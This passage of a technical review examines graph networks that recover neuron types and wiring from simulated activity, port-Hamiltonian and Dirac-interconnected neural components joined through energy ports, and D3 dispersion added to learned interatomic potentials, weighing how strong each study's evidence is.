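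## Recovering cell types and wiring from simulated neurons

The dust-grain model needed a size label for each grain, which the researchers took from its average height. Neurons of different types respond differently to the same input, but a recording of their activity contains no label that distinguishes them. Allier, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions*, trained a graph network on simulated activity to learn a label for every neuron, along with the wiring and the rules by which neurons respond.

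The method comes from earlier work on particles. The orbit model of Lemos and colleagues learned a mass for each body. In *Decomposing heterogeneous dynamical systems with graph neural networks*, Allier, Schneider and colleagues (2024) instead gave each particle a code of two learned numbers with no meaning assigned in advance. The code is an extra input to a shared function, which can therefore treat particles differently. In a simulation of 4,800 particles of three types, the codes formed three clusters that matched the true types with an accuracy of 1.00. Accuracy was 0.99 with 16 types but fell to 0.78 with 64, probably because the data contained too few examples of each interaction.

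### One equation for all neurons

For neurons, the network predicts how fast each neuron's activity $x_i$ changes:

$$\dot{x}_i \approx \phi(a_i, x_i) + \Omega_i(t)\sum_j W_{ij}\,\psi(a_i, a_j, x_j)$$

The update function $\phi$ describes what a neuron does without input, and the transfer function $\psi$ converts a sender's activity into a signal. Both are small neural networks shared by all neurons, but each neuron $i$ has its own code $a_i$. The weight $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. $\Omega_i(t)$ is a hidden external input that scales all the signals neuron $i$ receives, and most experiments leave it out. In the simplest experiments, $\psi$ depends only on the sender's activity.

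The simulator uses an equation of the same form as the learned model, with explicit formulas in place of the neural networks. The experiments therefore test whether training can find the parts when the researchers have already divided the model correctly, but not whether this division suits real neurons.

Even with the right division, different combinations of weights and functions can make the same accurate predictions. If training flips the sign of every weight and of the transfer function $\psi$, the predictions stay the same, but excitation and inhibition are swapped. Allier and colleagues prevent this by penalising any downward slope in $\psi$, so that a more active neuron sends a larger signal. Training could also add a constant $c$ to $\psi$, which adds $c\sum_j W_{ij}$ to the input of neuron $i$, and subtract the same amount in $\phi$. A penalty on $\phi(a_i, 0)$ discourages this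 by keeping an isolated neuron at zero activity if it starts there.

A third penalty, on the size of the weights, pushes unneeded connections towards zero. It made accurate recovery possible when only 5% of the possible connections existed. A fourth penalizes $\phi$ where it rises with activity, to avoid runaway excitation. The researchers used it only in the experiment with external input. It partly conflicts with the true dynamics there, because one of the four simulated types follows $-x + 2\tanh(x)$, which rises near zero.

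None of these penalties fixes the scale, since doubling $\psi$ and halving all the weights changes nothing. When all neurons share one transfer function, the whole wiring matrix is known up to a single factor, which doesn't affect the relative strengths of connections.

Neurons of one type may also end up with scattered codes, because $\phi$ can produce the same curve from two different codes. To correct this, every four passes through the data, the program samples each neuron's update curve at 1,000 activity levels and groups neurons with similar curves. It gives all members of a group their median code, retrains $\phi$ to produce the group's median curve from that code, and then resumes normal training. If the neurons' properties varied continuously, this grouping could create types that don't exist, and the 2024 paper recommends it only when the codes already suggest a few distinct groups.

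### Nearly perfect recovery in simulation

The main experiment used 1,000 neurons of four types, all connected to one another, with activity recorded at 100,000 time points. The table compares it with several variations.

| Experiment | Neurons | R² for the wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Four types | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Same data, but the model treats all neurons as identical | 1,000 | 0.92 |
| Larger network, with noise | 8,000 | 1.00 |
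| Hidden external input | 2,048 | 0.99 |
| Transfer function depends on both sender and receiver | 1,000 | 0.99 |

In the main experiment, clustering the codes also identified every neuron's type correctly. With 32 types, accuracy was still 0.99. Each neuron's activity depends only on its own incoming weights, so recovering the 64 million weights in the network of 8,000 neurons requires less data than one might expect. For 1,000 neurons, results improved little beyond about 20,000 time points, or 20 for each incoming weight.

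The second row shows that a high R² does not mean a model is correct. A model that was wrong about every difference between neurons still reached 0.92, although its rollouts were much worse. The score for the wiring can also be high when the functions contain errors. When the transfer function depended on both neurons, symbolic regression missed a small linear term in nine of the twelve functions that contained one.

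In the experiment with external input, a changing pattern scaled the signals reaching half of the neurons. The model recovered this pattern with an R² of 0.99. The learned input and incoming weights were also within about 6% of their true scale, even though doubling a neuron's input and halving its incoming weights would not have affected the predictions.

### Rearranging a trained network

After training the model, Allier and colleagues changed the proportions of neuron types and the density of the wiring, then compared the model's rollouts with a simulation of the same altered network.

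| Network | Proportions of the types | Connections | R² after 400 steps | R² after 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 25% each | 1,000,000 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| First rearrangement | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 243,831 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Second rearrangement | 60%, 40%, two types absent | 487,401 | 1.0 | 0.975 |

The learned functions clearly work in combinations that training never included. Oddly, the model predicts the altered networks better than the one it was trained on, probably because the altered networks are easier to predict. Random networks with strong connections tend to be chaotic, so small errors grow quickly, and removing connections weakens the input to each neuron. The scores fit this explanation, since the sparsest network has the highest score and the densest has the lowest.

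The rearranged scores therefore don't show how much the rearrangement reduced accuracy. A model trained from the start on the altered network would provide the missing comparison. Rearranging the model that treats all neurons as identical would also help. If that model scored almost as well, the test would provide little evidence about whether the learned types were correct.

The match with the simulator is moderate evidence of composability, but the test is less strict because the parts came from a single training run. A code from a separately trained model would probably represent something different when given to $\phi$, as with NIIP's latent vectors.

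Some of these parts might still work if they were actually swapped between models. The output of $\phi$ is a rate of change of activity, which has the same units in every model, so an experimenter could move $\phi$ with its codes and use it to update neurons in another network. Moving $\psi$ would be harder, because the weights in the second network would have to be rescaled to match it. Allier and colleagues report neither experiment.

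### A simulated fly with realistic wiring

In a follow-up, *Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity*, Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld replaced the random wiring with that of a fruit fly. They used a simulation of the fly's visual system with 13,741 neurons of 65 types and about 434,000 connections, wired according to a connectome, a map of the connections in a real brain. The activity is still artificial, and the simulator's developers set its 734 free parameters by training it to estimate motion in video, not by fitting it to neural recordings (*FlyHack*, 2026).

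The graph network received the list of connected pairs and the video shown to the simulated fly, and had to learn the connection strengths, the neurons' codes and the two functions. The scale problem is worse here than in the random networks because the transfer function depends on the sender's code and the update function can rescale the incoming sum, so every neuron can have its own unknown scale factor. In *GNN Results*, Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld estimate these factors from the slopes of the learned functions and remove them before comparing the weights with the true ones. The correction doesn't require knowing the true wiring, so it would also work on real data.

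*GNN Testing* repeats the rearrangement test in a stricter form. Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld removed a random half of the connections from both the simulator and the trained model, without retraining. They had also measured rollouts with the wiring intact, which gives the baseline that the earlier test lacked. The table shows root-mean-square errors in the neurons' voltages for models trained with different amounts of random noise in the neurons' activity. All rollouts use noise-free data.

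| Noise during training | R² for the wiring | Rollout error, intact wiring | Rollout error, half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.0085 | 0.192 |
| Low | 0.99 | 0.022 | 0.117 |
| High | 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.052 |

Of the three models, the one trained without noise predicted the intact circuit best, but it predicted the altered circuit worst and recovered the wiring least accurately. Accuracy on the intact circuit was therefore a poor basis for choosing a model with reliable parts. Noise probably helps because it disturbs each neuron separately, which makes it possible to distinguish the effects of neurons whose activity usually rises and falls together.

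The researchers think the results strongly indicate that the model has learned the true computation. That is a fair conclusion for the model trained with high noise, whose predictions' average correlation with the true voltages fell from 0.984 to 0.971 after the removal. But for the model trained without noise, the correlation fell from 0.997 to 0.932 and the error rose more than twentyfold.

### Different runs, different wiring

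Training on the same data can also give different answers, depending on the random starting values. Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld report in *Agentic Hyper-Parameter Optimization* that five noise-free runs with default settings had an average R² of 0.64 for the wiring and a standard deviation of 0.17. With high noise, about a quarter of runs scored around 0.20, and the rest scored above 0.99. They had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, search for more reliable settings in about 600 trials. The best settings raised the average to between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on the noise level, but about 8% of runs with noise still failed badly.

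In this search, the agent judged each trial by comparing the learned wiring with the true wiring, which would be unknown in a real experiment. With real recordings, researchers could only compare runs with one another. Disagreement would show that some runs were wrong, but the comparison would not detect an error that all the runs shared.

### What real recordings would add

All these tests use simulated activity, and several follow-up experiments reproduce the difficulties of real data one at a time. One difficulty is measurement error. Unlike noise in the neurons themselves, it makes recovery worse, because calculating rates of change amplifies it, as it did for the dust grains. In *Robustness to Measurement Noise*, Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld found that R² for the wiring fell from 0.96 with the smallest errors to 0.76 with the largest, which also shrank the learned weights to about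 half their true size. The smooth weighting used for the dust grains might help here.

Leaving true connections out of the wiring map harms weight recovery more than adding false ones. In *Robustness to Edge Removal*, Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld left 2% of the true connections out of the map given to the model, which lowered R² for the remaining weights from 0.99 to 0.87. In *Robustness to Extra Null Edges*, they added four false connections for every real one, and R² was still 0.97. The model can set the weight of a false connection to zero, but it has to attribute the effect of a missing connection to something else.

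Real experiments also miss some neurons. In the 2024 particle simulations, hiding 10% of the particles reduced the accuracy of the recovered types from 1.00 to 0.67. Allier and colleagues recovered most of the loss by adding "ghost" particles to the model, but this helped little with particles under gravity. *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* describes a graph network that also uses extra nodes to represent unrecorded neurons.

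Hidden inputs are harder to recover in the fly than in the random networks. In *GNN + INR*, Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld had the model infer both the video and the circuit, and obtained an R² of 0.67 for the video after correcting its scale and offset with the true values. Allier and colleagues note that their simulations of random networks also leave out features such as connections that change over time, delays, and chemical signals that spread by diffusion. Many recordings also measure voltage only indirectly, through the fluorescence of a dye or protein that responds to calcium.

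Results from a different method suggest how large the combined effect could be. In *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026) inferred connections in a simulated network of 20 neurons and from recordings of the worm *C. elegans*. Their score was the probability that a real connection ranks above an unconnected pair, so guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 0.83 on the simulated network but only 0.58 on the worm when compared with its anatomical wiring. The worm recordings had four images per second, too few to follow fast signals, and covered only some of its 302 neurons.

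The anatomical map is also an imperfect reference, because neurons influence each other through chemicals released outside their connections. The score was 0.64 against a map made by stimulating individual neurons and observing the responses. Such experiments are a better test of a model's parts than anatomy alone. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* uses stimulation data to fit a linear model constrained by the worm's wiring.

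Larger datasets are becoming available for zebrafish. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) provides recordings of more than 70,000 neurons, with about 4.9 billion possible connections. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* project has recorded a young zebrafish's brain activity and mapped the same animal's wiring. Researchers could train a graph network on such activity alone, then score the inferred connections against the wiring map. To repeat the rearrangement test, they would also need recordings made after silencing known neurons.

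## Joining separately trained physical components through ports

Moving a transfer function from one neuron model to another would require rescaling it, because training doesn't fix the units of its output. Engineers avoid this problem when they assemble models of machines and circuits, because the components connect only through physical quantities such as force and velocity. Since 2022, a few research groups have separately trained neural networks that connect in the same way, joined them and compared the combined model with a simulator.

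### Power as a pair of variables

A port is a point where a component exchanges energy with other components. Each port has two variables, a flow and an effort, and their product is the power passing through it.

| Domain | Flow | Effort | Components that store energy | Components that lose energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | Velocity | Force | Spring, mass | Damper |
| Electrical | Current | Voltage | Capacitor, inductor | Resistor |
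| Hydraulic | Volume flow | Pressure | Reservoir, moving fluid | Fluid resistor |

Consider a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$ whose other end is fixed to a wall. The spring's state is its elongation $q$, and its energy is $\tfrac12 kq^2$. The mass's state is its momentum $p$, and its energy is $p^2/2m$. If $H$ is the sum of the two energies, its slopes are the spring's force, $\partial H/\partial q = kq$, and the mass's velocity, $\partial H/\partial p = p/m$. The connection makes the spring lengthen at the velocity of the mass and pull the mass back with its force:

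$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

With a stiffness of 2 and an elongation of 0.3, the spring pulls with a force of 0.6. If the mass is moving outwards at 0.5, the spring gains energy at a rate of 0.3 and the mass loses it at the same rate. The connection transfers energy without storing any. This would remain true if a neural network replaced either energy function, because the coefficients $+1$ and $-1$ in the two equations cancel when the energy rates are added.

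Systems of this kind are called port-Hamiltonian, and their general form is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (J - R)\,\nabla H(x) + G\,u$$

where $x$ is the state and $u$ the external input. $J$ holds the connections and is skew-symmetric, meaning that each entry has a partner of opposite sign across the diagonal. $R$ describes energy losses and $G$ the points where inputs enter. As *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) points out, a researcher who knows that a system has no friction can set $R$ to zero, and the trained model will then conserve its learned energy exactly. Joining such systems through a connection that preserves power gives another system of the same kind, with a total energy equal to the sum of the parts, according to *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025). Unlike NIIP's trajectory scores, these are energies in the physical sense, so there is a correct result when someone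 adds them.

### Two springs trained apart

Neary and Topcu (2022), in *Compositional Learning of Dynamical System Models Using Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained separate networks on two simulated systems, each a mass on a spring with nonlinear damping. The networks learned the energy, the damping and the effect of inputs, while the researchers supplied $J$. To join the models, they detached the second spring from its wall and attached it to the first mass. In the equations, they added the energies and placed the two connection matrices in one larger matrix:

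$$H = H_1(x_1) + H_2(x_2), \qquad J = \begin{bmatrix} J_1 & C \\ -C^\top & J_2 \end{bmatrix}$$

The block $C$ holds the new connection. Here it has a single nonzero entry, through which the second spring pulls on the first mass. The corresponding entry of $-C^\top$ makes the first mass's velocity shorten the second spring.

Neary and Topcu trained each network on 100 recordings of its own system, then tested the joined model on 20 recordings of the joined system, which neither network had seen. The joined model's error fell as the errors of the two separate models fell during training. When they treated $C$ as unknown, they could recover it from four single-step observations of the joined system, because $C$ has only four entries and the equations are linear in $C$ once the energies and damping are learned. They also joined ten copies of the trained models in a chain and shook one end. In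 a plot, the predicted wave travelling along the chain closely matched the simulator's.

Neary and Topcu proved an upper limit on the error in a joined model's predicted rates of change, and concluded that more accurate separate models will give a more accurate joined model. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the limit also depends on the error in the slopes of each energy function, which a model's own predictions may not reveal. For example, the motion of a mass depends on the sum of the spring force and the damping, so a model could get the sum right but the spring force slightly wrong. After joining, the spring force acts on the neighbouring mass but the damping does not, so the errors would no longer cancel.

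The paper states that no baseline was possible because a single model could not learn the joined system without data from that system. But the paper's simulator could have produced such data, and a model trained on the data would have provided the strictest grade of comparison.

In *Port-metriplectic neural networks*, Hernández, Badías and colleagues (2022) also learned complex systems in parts and made predictions for the whole. They extended the port equations so that the learned physics conserves energy and never reduces entropy.

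### Circuits with a known layout

Connecting components often creates algebraic constraints, which are equations that contain no rates of change. In a circuit, for example, the currents flowing into a junction must sum to zero at every moment. The equations of Neary and Topcu can't include such constraints. *Neural Port-Hamiltonian Differential Algebraic Equations for Compositional Learning of Electrical Networks* (Neary, Tsao and Topcu, 2024) adds them for circuits whose layout is known. The user supplies matrices of −1, 0 and 1 that record which components connect to which junctions, and neural networks learn the laws of the resistors, capacitors and inductors. A program then differentiates the constraints to turn the model into ordinary differential equations, which are easier to train.

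The first test used a circuit that imitates a nerve cell. The model's predictions violated the true constraints about a tenth as much as those of a neural ODE, a network that learns the rates of change directly, without any physical structure.

They then trained models of individual power units and joined ten of them into a model of a small electricity grid, with a transmission line between every pair. They represented the 45 lines with formulas, using known resistances and inductances. Without retraining, the model of the whole grid had errors comparable to those of the single-unit models.

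Because the added lines are physical, this test of extending by hand has a correct result, unlike NIIP's goals and no-go areas. The test reaches the middle grade of evidence, but it was fairly easy because all the components followed linear laws and the ten units apparently had identical electrical values.

### Learning the layout

*Poisson-Dirac Neural Networks for Modeling Coupled Dynamical Systems across Domains* (Khosrovian, Yaguchi and colleagues, 2024) introduced PoDiNN, a model that removes the need to know the layout. It learns a matrix of coefficients that determine how strongly each component's output acts on every other component's input, and uses separate functions to describe the components themselves. The user still has to specify how many components of each type there are.

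They tested it on Chua's circuit, a chaotic circuit with two capacitors, an inductor, a resistor and a nonlinear diode. They counted a coefficient as zero if it was at least 1,000 times smaller than another. In all ten training runs, the remaining coefficients gave the correct circuit diagram. The model also recovered the diode's law almost perfectly over the voltage range of the training data, although the recordings did not include the current through the diode. In a hydraulic system with two pistons, the learned coefficients matched the pistons' areas, 1.0 and 0.3, to five significant figures.

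Khosrovian and colleagues note that more complex circuits can have several layouts that behave identically, and that the model will find one of them. A recovered diagram is therefore not always the only possible one.

They also tested what happens when the user specifies the wrong number of components. For a system with three dampers, they measured how much of a test run passed before the error exceeded a threshold. This was 58% when the model had three dampers and about 60% when it had four or five, but at most 0.1% when it had fewer. A missing damper is therefore easy to detect from the error, but an extra one is not, because the model can give it no effect or make it copy another damper.

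### Why reduction mixes parts with connections

PoDiNN has to express a system as ordinary differential equations. If the connections impose constraints, this requires eliminating variables (reduction). The coefficients that are supposed to describe only the connections then also contain some information about the components.

Khosrovian and colleagues work through an example with two masses, each on its own spring, fixed together so that they always move at the same velocity. Let $F$ be the total force of the two springs. The masses share this force in proportion to their size:

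$$\frac{dp_1}{dt} = -\frac{m_1}{m_1+m_2}\,F, \qquad \frac{dp_2}{dt} = -\frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,F$$

With masses of 1 and 3, the learned connection coefficients would be 0.25 and 0.75, and both masses would accelerate at $0.25F$. If we then replace the mass of 3 with a mass of 1, the coefficients stay the same, so the model predicts accelerations of $0.25F$ and $0.75F$, and the two masses move apart even though they are rigidly joined. The correct acceleration is $0.5F$ for both. The connection has not changed, but the learned coefficients are correct only for the original masses.

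Energy losses have a similar problem in the form that Neary and Topcu used, where $R$ combines each damper with the way it is attached. A damper of strength 2 attached directly has the same effect as one of strength 0.5 attached through a lever that doubles its velocity, because the lever also doubles the force and the effect therefore grows with the square of the lever's ratio. We can't tell these two arrangements apart from $R$ alone.

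Some systems have no suitable reduced form with constant connections. When three nonlinear springs meet at a massless point, their forces must balance at every moment. The point's velocity is then the average velocity of the masses at the other ends, weighted by each spring's current stiffness, so the connection coefficients in the reduced equations would change as the springs stretch.

### Keeping the connections as equations

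*Dirac-Interconnected Neural Elements* (Li, Khosrovian and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a model that learns both the layout and the components without reduction. Dirac-interconnected neural elements (DINEs) keep every port variable and represent the connections as a list of linear equations.

For the mass on a spring, let power count as positive when it leaves a component. The spring then has flow $f_s = -dq/dt$ and effort $e_s = kq$, and the mass has flow $f_m = p/m$ and effort $e_m = -dp/dt$. Two equations describe the connection:

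$$f_s + f_m = 0, \qquad e_s - e_m = 0$$

Neither equation contains the stiffness or the mass, so changing a component does not change the equations. The total power is $e_s f_s + e_m f_m = e_s(f_s + f_m) = 0$. The set of flows and efforts that satisfy such equations is called a Dirac structure if the total power is always zero and there are as many independent equations as ports.

A learned list of equations would not normally satisfy these conditions. Li and colleagues guarantee them by taking the coefficients from an orthogonal matrix, whose rows are perpendicular to one another. The first rows give the equations for flows, and the remaining rows give the equations for efforts. Flows that satisfy their equations are perpendicular to the first rows, so they are combinations of the remaining rows. Efforts are likewise combinations of the first rows. Any allowed flows and efforts are therefore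 perpendicular to each other, so the total power is zero whatever values training produces.

During training, an additional network estimates the state and the unobserved port variables at each moment. This network, the component laws and the connections are adjusted together so that the estimates fit the recordings and satisfy the equations. After training, the additional network is discarded, and a numerical solver predicts motion from the learned equations.

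On the system of three springs meeting at a point, DINEs had a mean squared error more than 8,000 times lower than a neural ODE's. PoDiNN did even worse than the neural ODE, as expected for a system outside its scope. After Li and colleagues simplified the learned equations by row reduction, the coefficients were 0, 1 and −1 to three decimal places, and in one equation the three spring forces summed to zero. A version that only penalised violations of the Dirac conditions failed to produce complete predictions in three of five runs.

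They also recovered the layout of a circuit with four capacitors and seven resistors from ten of its 13 currents, without observing the capacitors' charges or the currents through three of the resistors.

The user has to specify how many of the equations concern flows. For the three springs, the correct number is two. Choosing three, four or five made the error roughly 15,000 to 20,000 times higher, and choosing one made the solver fail. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because a small validation set is enough to reveal a wrong choice. They tested this on only one system, which has six ports and so few options to try.

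### The scale at an interface

Joining two trained DINEs requires only two more equations. If the ports to be joined are A and B, these are

$$f_A + f_B = 0, \qquad e_A - e_B = 0$$

with signs that depend on how each port is oriented. For two masses bolted together, they state that the velocities are equal and the forces equal and opposite. The solver works out the force between the masses at every step, so nobody has to derive new equations for the joined system.

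The equations are correct only if both models use the same units at the port, and a model can predict its own system perfectly in the wrong units. Suppose a model has learned masses, stiffnesses and damping that are all twice their true values. With no external force, the predicted motion would still be correct. A known external force would reveal the error unless the model's learned connection to the port doubled that force too. In that case, because the connection preserves power, the velocity at the port would be twice the velocity of the mass behind it. If someone joined this model to a correctly scaled one, its mass would move at half the speed of the mass it was bolted to.

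Li and colleagues correct this after training, without changing the predictions for the separate systems. In a direct connection, without levers or pistons, every coefficient should be 0, 1 or −1. If the port velocity is twice an observed velocity, they halve it and rescale the learned masses and forces to match. The same effect appeared in the circuit, where one resistor whose current was not observed had coefficients of about 1.43 throughout its equation, which means that the model had learned that current on its own scale. The correction requires knowing that the connection is direct and having an observed variable in physical units for comparison, and neither is available for the latent vectors that link the parts of many learned world models.

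When this correction is unavailable, the experimenter must take measurements at the port. One of the mechanical systems had three springs in a row between the port and a wall. Adding the same constant tension to all three would change the force at the port. It would not change the motion, because the extra pulls on each mass cancel. Li and colleagues used four measurements of the port force to find the scale and the constant.

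### Joined systems compared with a simulator

In the first test, one model learned a chain of three masses, three springs and two dampers, and another learned two masses joined by a spring and a damper. Li and colleagues joined the end of the chain rigidly to one of the two masses. In the second test, they connected a hydraulic system to a system of masses and springs through a piston of unknown area. The area determines how much fluid the piston moves and how strongly the pressure pushes it. They estimated the area from four states of the joined system, so this test did not rely only on data from the separate systems.

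For comparison, they joined pairs of neural ODEs in the same way, each with an extra network to predict the missing variable at the port. They trained each separate model on 100 recordings of 500 steps and ran the tests for 10,000 steps.

| Test | Model | Mean squared error | Share of the run before the error exceeds $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid coupling | Neural ODEs | $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.2% |
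| Rigid coupling | DINEs | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 97% |
| Hydraulic and mechanical | Neural ODEs | $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.4% |
| Hydraulic and mechanical | DINEs | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 83% |
| Reused spring | DINEs | $7.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | 97% |

For the rigid coupling, the typical error was about 0.0003 for DINEs and about 0.004 for the neural ODEs, in a system whose springs stretch by amounts on the order of 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the neural ODEs' predictions also look reasonable in a plot. A more than 150-fold difference in squared error was therefore hard to see by eye, which suggests that NIIP's pictures of swapped potentials could establish little. In the hydraulic test, the 83% is an average over five training runs with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so at least one run probably did much worse than the others.

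The reused spring is the clearest case of a single component working outside the model it was trained in. Li and colleagues took the middle spring from the trained chain, used the learned connections to correct its scale, froze it, and placed it between two masses in a new system where known formulas described everything else. They never measured the spring's force. The joined system closely followed a simulation with the true spring law, $0.3q + 0.1q^3$.

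The low error is partly due to the exact formulas used for the rest of the system, as the paper points out. It would be easier to interpret if compared with the error of a simple substitute, such as a linear spring with force $0.3q$. If the linear spring did almost as well, the test would provide little evidence about whether the model had learned the curvature of the law.

These results match the ground truth very closely and reach the middle grade for swapping. They do not reach the highest grade because Li and colleagues did not compare the joined systems with a model trained directly on those systems.

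For the two joined systems, Li and colleagues kept only test runs in which every state, input and port variable stayed within the range of the separate systems' training data. For the reused spring, they required the elongation to stay between the 1st and 99th percentiles of its training data. This sensibly separates the effect of joining from that of extrapolation, but in practice joined components often leave their training range, as the spring and the repulsion do in the worked example.

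### What the user has to supply

DINEs were given more prior information than the neural ODEs they were compared with. For DINEs, the user specifies how many components of each type the system contains, which recorded quantity belongs to which component, which components are linear, and how many of the connection equations concern flows. The neural ODEs were given only the number of variables, although their training data did include recordings of the port variables. Part of the advantage of DINEs must come from this additional information, which an engineer with a parts list would have but a physicist studying dust grains might not.

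All the recordings came from simulators and contained no noise. The training method may tolerate noise better than methods that differentiate recordings directly, because it compares proposed paths with the data and gets rates of change from those paths. Li and colleagues did not test this.

DINEs also can't represent some common machines, such as electric motors. In a motor, the current determines the torque and the speed determines the voltage, so the connection links efforts to flows. Engineers call this connection a gyrator. DINEs exclude it because each of their equations contains only flows or only efforts. Khosrovian and colleagues modeled a motor with PoDiNN, but they fixed the layout in advance and learned only the strength of the motor's coupling.

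DINEs also do not cover robot arms with several joints. In one description of such an arm, the connection equations change with the arm's position. In the other, the kinetic energy depends on the positions and momenta of all the joints together, so it does not split into one energy function per component.

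## Adding known physics to learned interatomic potentials, and merging them

Li and colleagues had to correct the scale of their trained components before joining them. Learned models of atoms mostly don't have this problem because they are trained on energies and forces from quantum calculations, which come in physical units. Chemists can therefore directly add any other energy in the same units, and they routinely do this with a formula called the D3 correction.

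An interatomic potential gives the energy of a group of atoms from their elements and positions, and the slopes of this energy give the forces. The usual reference is density functional theory (DFT), a quantum calculation of how electrons are distributed around the atoms. DFT relies on an approximation called a functional, and different functionals, such as PBE and the newer r²SCAN, give somewhat different energies for the same atoms. DFT is so slow that simulating a few thousand atoms for tens of picoseconds is near the practical limit. Researchers therefore train a network, usually a graph network, on DFT results and use it to simulate more atoms for longer.

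### The D3 formula and double counting

Dispersion is a weak attraction between atoms that comes from correlated fluctuations of their electrons. It helps hold molecular crystals and liquids together, but many functionals, including PBE, miss most of it at long distances. D3 estimates the missing energy from the atoms' elements and positions alone. With the network's energy, the total is

$$E = E_{\text{net}} + E_{\text{D3}}, \qquad E_{\text{D3}} = -\sum_{i<j}\left(\frac{s_6\,C_6^{ij}}{r_{ij}^6 + d_{ij}^6} + \frac{s_8\,C_8^{ij}}{r_{ij}^8 + d_{ij}^8}\right)$$

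$r_{ij}$ is the distance between atoms $i$ and $j$. The coefficients $C_6^{ij}$ and $C_8^{ij}$ set how strongly the atoms attract each other, and depend on the two elements and on how many neighbours each atom has. The length $d_{ij}$ keeps the energy finite when the atoms are close, where the functional already describes their interaction. The scale factors $s_6$ and $s_8$ and the constants behind $d_{ij}$ are specific to each functional, because functionals miss different amounts of the attraction.

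Chemists designed D3 as an addition to DFT, so the result to aim for is $E_{\text{DFT}} + E_{\text{D3}}$. If the training calculations left out dispersion, the network approximates $E_{\text{DFT}}$, and the error of the sum is

$$(E_{\text{net}} + E_{\text{D3}}) - (E_{\text{DFT}} + E_{\text{D3}}) = E_{\text{net}} - E_{\text{DFT}}$$

The formula cancels, so adding it causes no error beyond the network's own. There is also a correct result to match, unlike with NIIP's hand-written preferences over trajectories.

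Adding D3 to a learned potential counts dispersion twice if the training energies already included it. Suppose the functional gives two molecules an interaction energy of −0.10 eV, and D3 contributes another −0.05 eV. A network trained on the uncorrected energies learns −0.10 eV, and adding D3 gives the correct −0.15 eV. If the network is instead trained on D3-corrected energies, it learns −0.15 eV, and adding D3 again gives −0.20 eV. Because D3 depends only on the elements and positions of the atoms, a researcher with D3-corrected data can subtract the D3 contribution from every training energy and force, train on the remainder, and add D3 back to the network's predictions.

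The network's range also matters, because most learned potentials pass messages only between atoms closer than a cutoff of several ångströms (tenths of a nanometre). If the training data included dispersion, the network can learn it only as far as its messages reach. Adding the full dispersion formula would then count the attraction twice at short range, but leaving it out would omit the weak attraction at long range.

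### An optional correction in PFP v8

PFP v8 is a commercial potential for materials and molecules that covers up to 96 elements. Shinagawa, Takamoto and colleagues (2026) describe in *Matlantis-PFP v8* how they trained a single network on several sets of calculations made with different functionals. A label on each atom sets which functional the network imitates, and the user chooses the label at test time. Users can add the D3 dispersion correction when the network imitates PBE or r²SCAN, but not when it imitates a third functional, ωB97X-D, presumably because that functional already includes a dispersion term.

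Shinagawa and colleagues added dispersion separately because their network relies on cutoffs. Its last two layers connect atoms up to 9 Å apart, while their version of D3 extends to 14 Å. The original D3 formula extends to about 50 Å, but evaluating it would have taken about as long as running the network.

They tested the sum on 1,263 energy differences between molecules, taken from a standard benchmark with highly accurate reference values. The table gives weighted average errors in kilocalories per mole.

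| Method | All, without D3 | All, with D3 | Attraction between molecules, without D3 | Attraction between molecules, with D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFP imitating r²SCAN | 10.51 | 9.28 | 13.52 | 10.60 |
| PFP imitating PBE | 15.43 | 11.54 | 19.69 | 13.26 |
| PBE itself | 14.58 | 10.62 | 17.72 | 11.23 |

D3 lowers the overall error by 3.9 for the network imitating PBE and by 4.0 for PBE itself. For attraction between molecules, the reductions are 6.4 and 6.5. The formula therefore reduces the network's error almost as much as it reduces the error of the calculation the network replaces. For the basic properties and reactions of small molecules, where dispersion matters little, D3 changes the network's error by less than 0.05.

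This is solid middle-grade evidence for extending by hand on the report's scale, because the sum can be checked against both accurate reference values and the intended calculation. The strictest comparison would have been with a model trained on PBE or r²SCAN energies that already included D3, but Shinagawa and colleagues did not train one.

D3 also improved the predicted surface energies of eight metals, meaning the energy needed to create a new surface. For the r²SCAN version, the average error fell from 0.27 to 0.21 joules per square metre, close to the experimental uncertainty of about 0.2. However, the correction overshot, moving the average bias from 0.27 to −0.15.

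### Outputs with and without dispersion in one model

Batatia, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories*, also trained one model on several functionals, but gave it a separate small output network, or head, for each functional. All the heads share the same internal features. The researchers first trained the model, a graph network from the MACE family, on 100 million crystal structures. They then trained it on crystals, surfaces and molecules together, so that chemistry learned from one dataset would improve predictions for the others.

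They added D3 when testing the PBE head on systems where dispersion matters. They left it off the head trained on molecules calculated with ωB97M-VV10, a functional that already includes dispersion through a different formula. Whether adding D3 is correct therefore depends on the head, and a user has to know how each head's training data were made.

Sharing features creates a subtler risk of counting dispersion twice. Two of the molecular datasets included dispersion, and Batatia and colleagues wanted the PBE head to benefit from training on them. If the head also picked up some of the dispersion, adding D3 would duplicate that part. The results suggest that any such double counting does little harm. On 150 strained shapes of three drug-like molecules, the PBE head with D3 had an average error of 4.80 kilocalories per mole, against 4.91 for an actual PBE calculation with D3. Before training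 on the other datasets, the model's error was 10.39.

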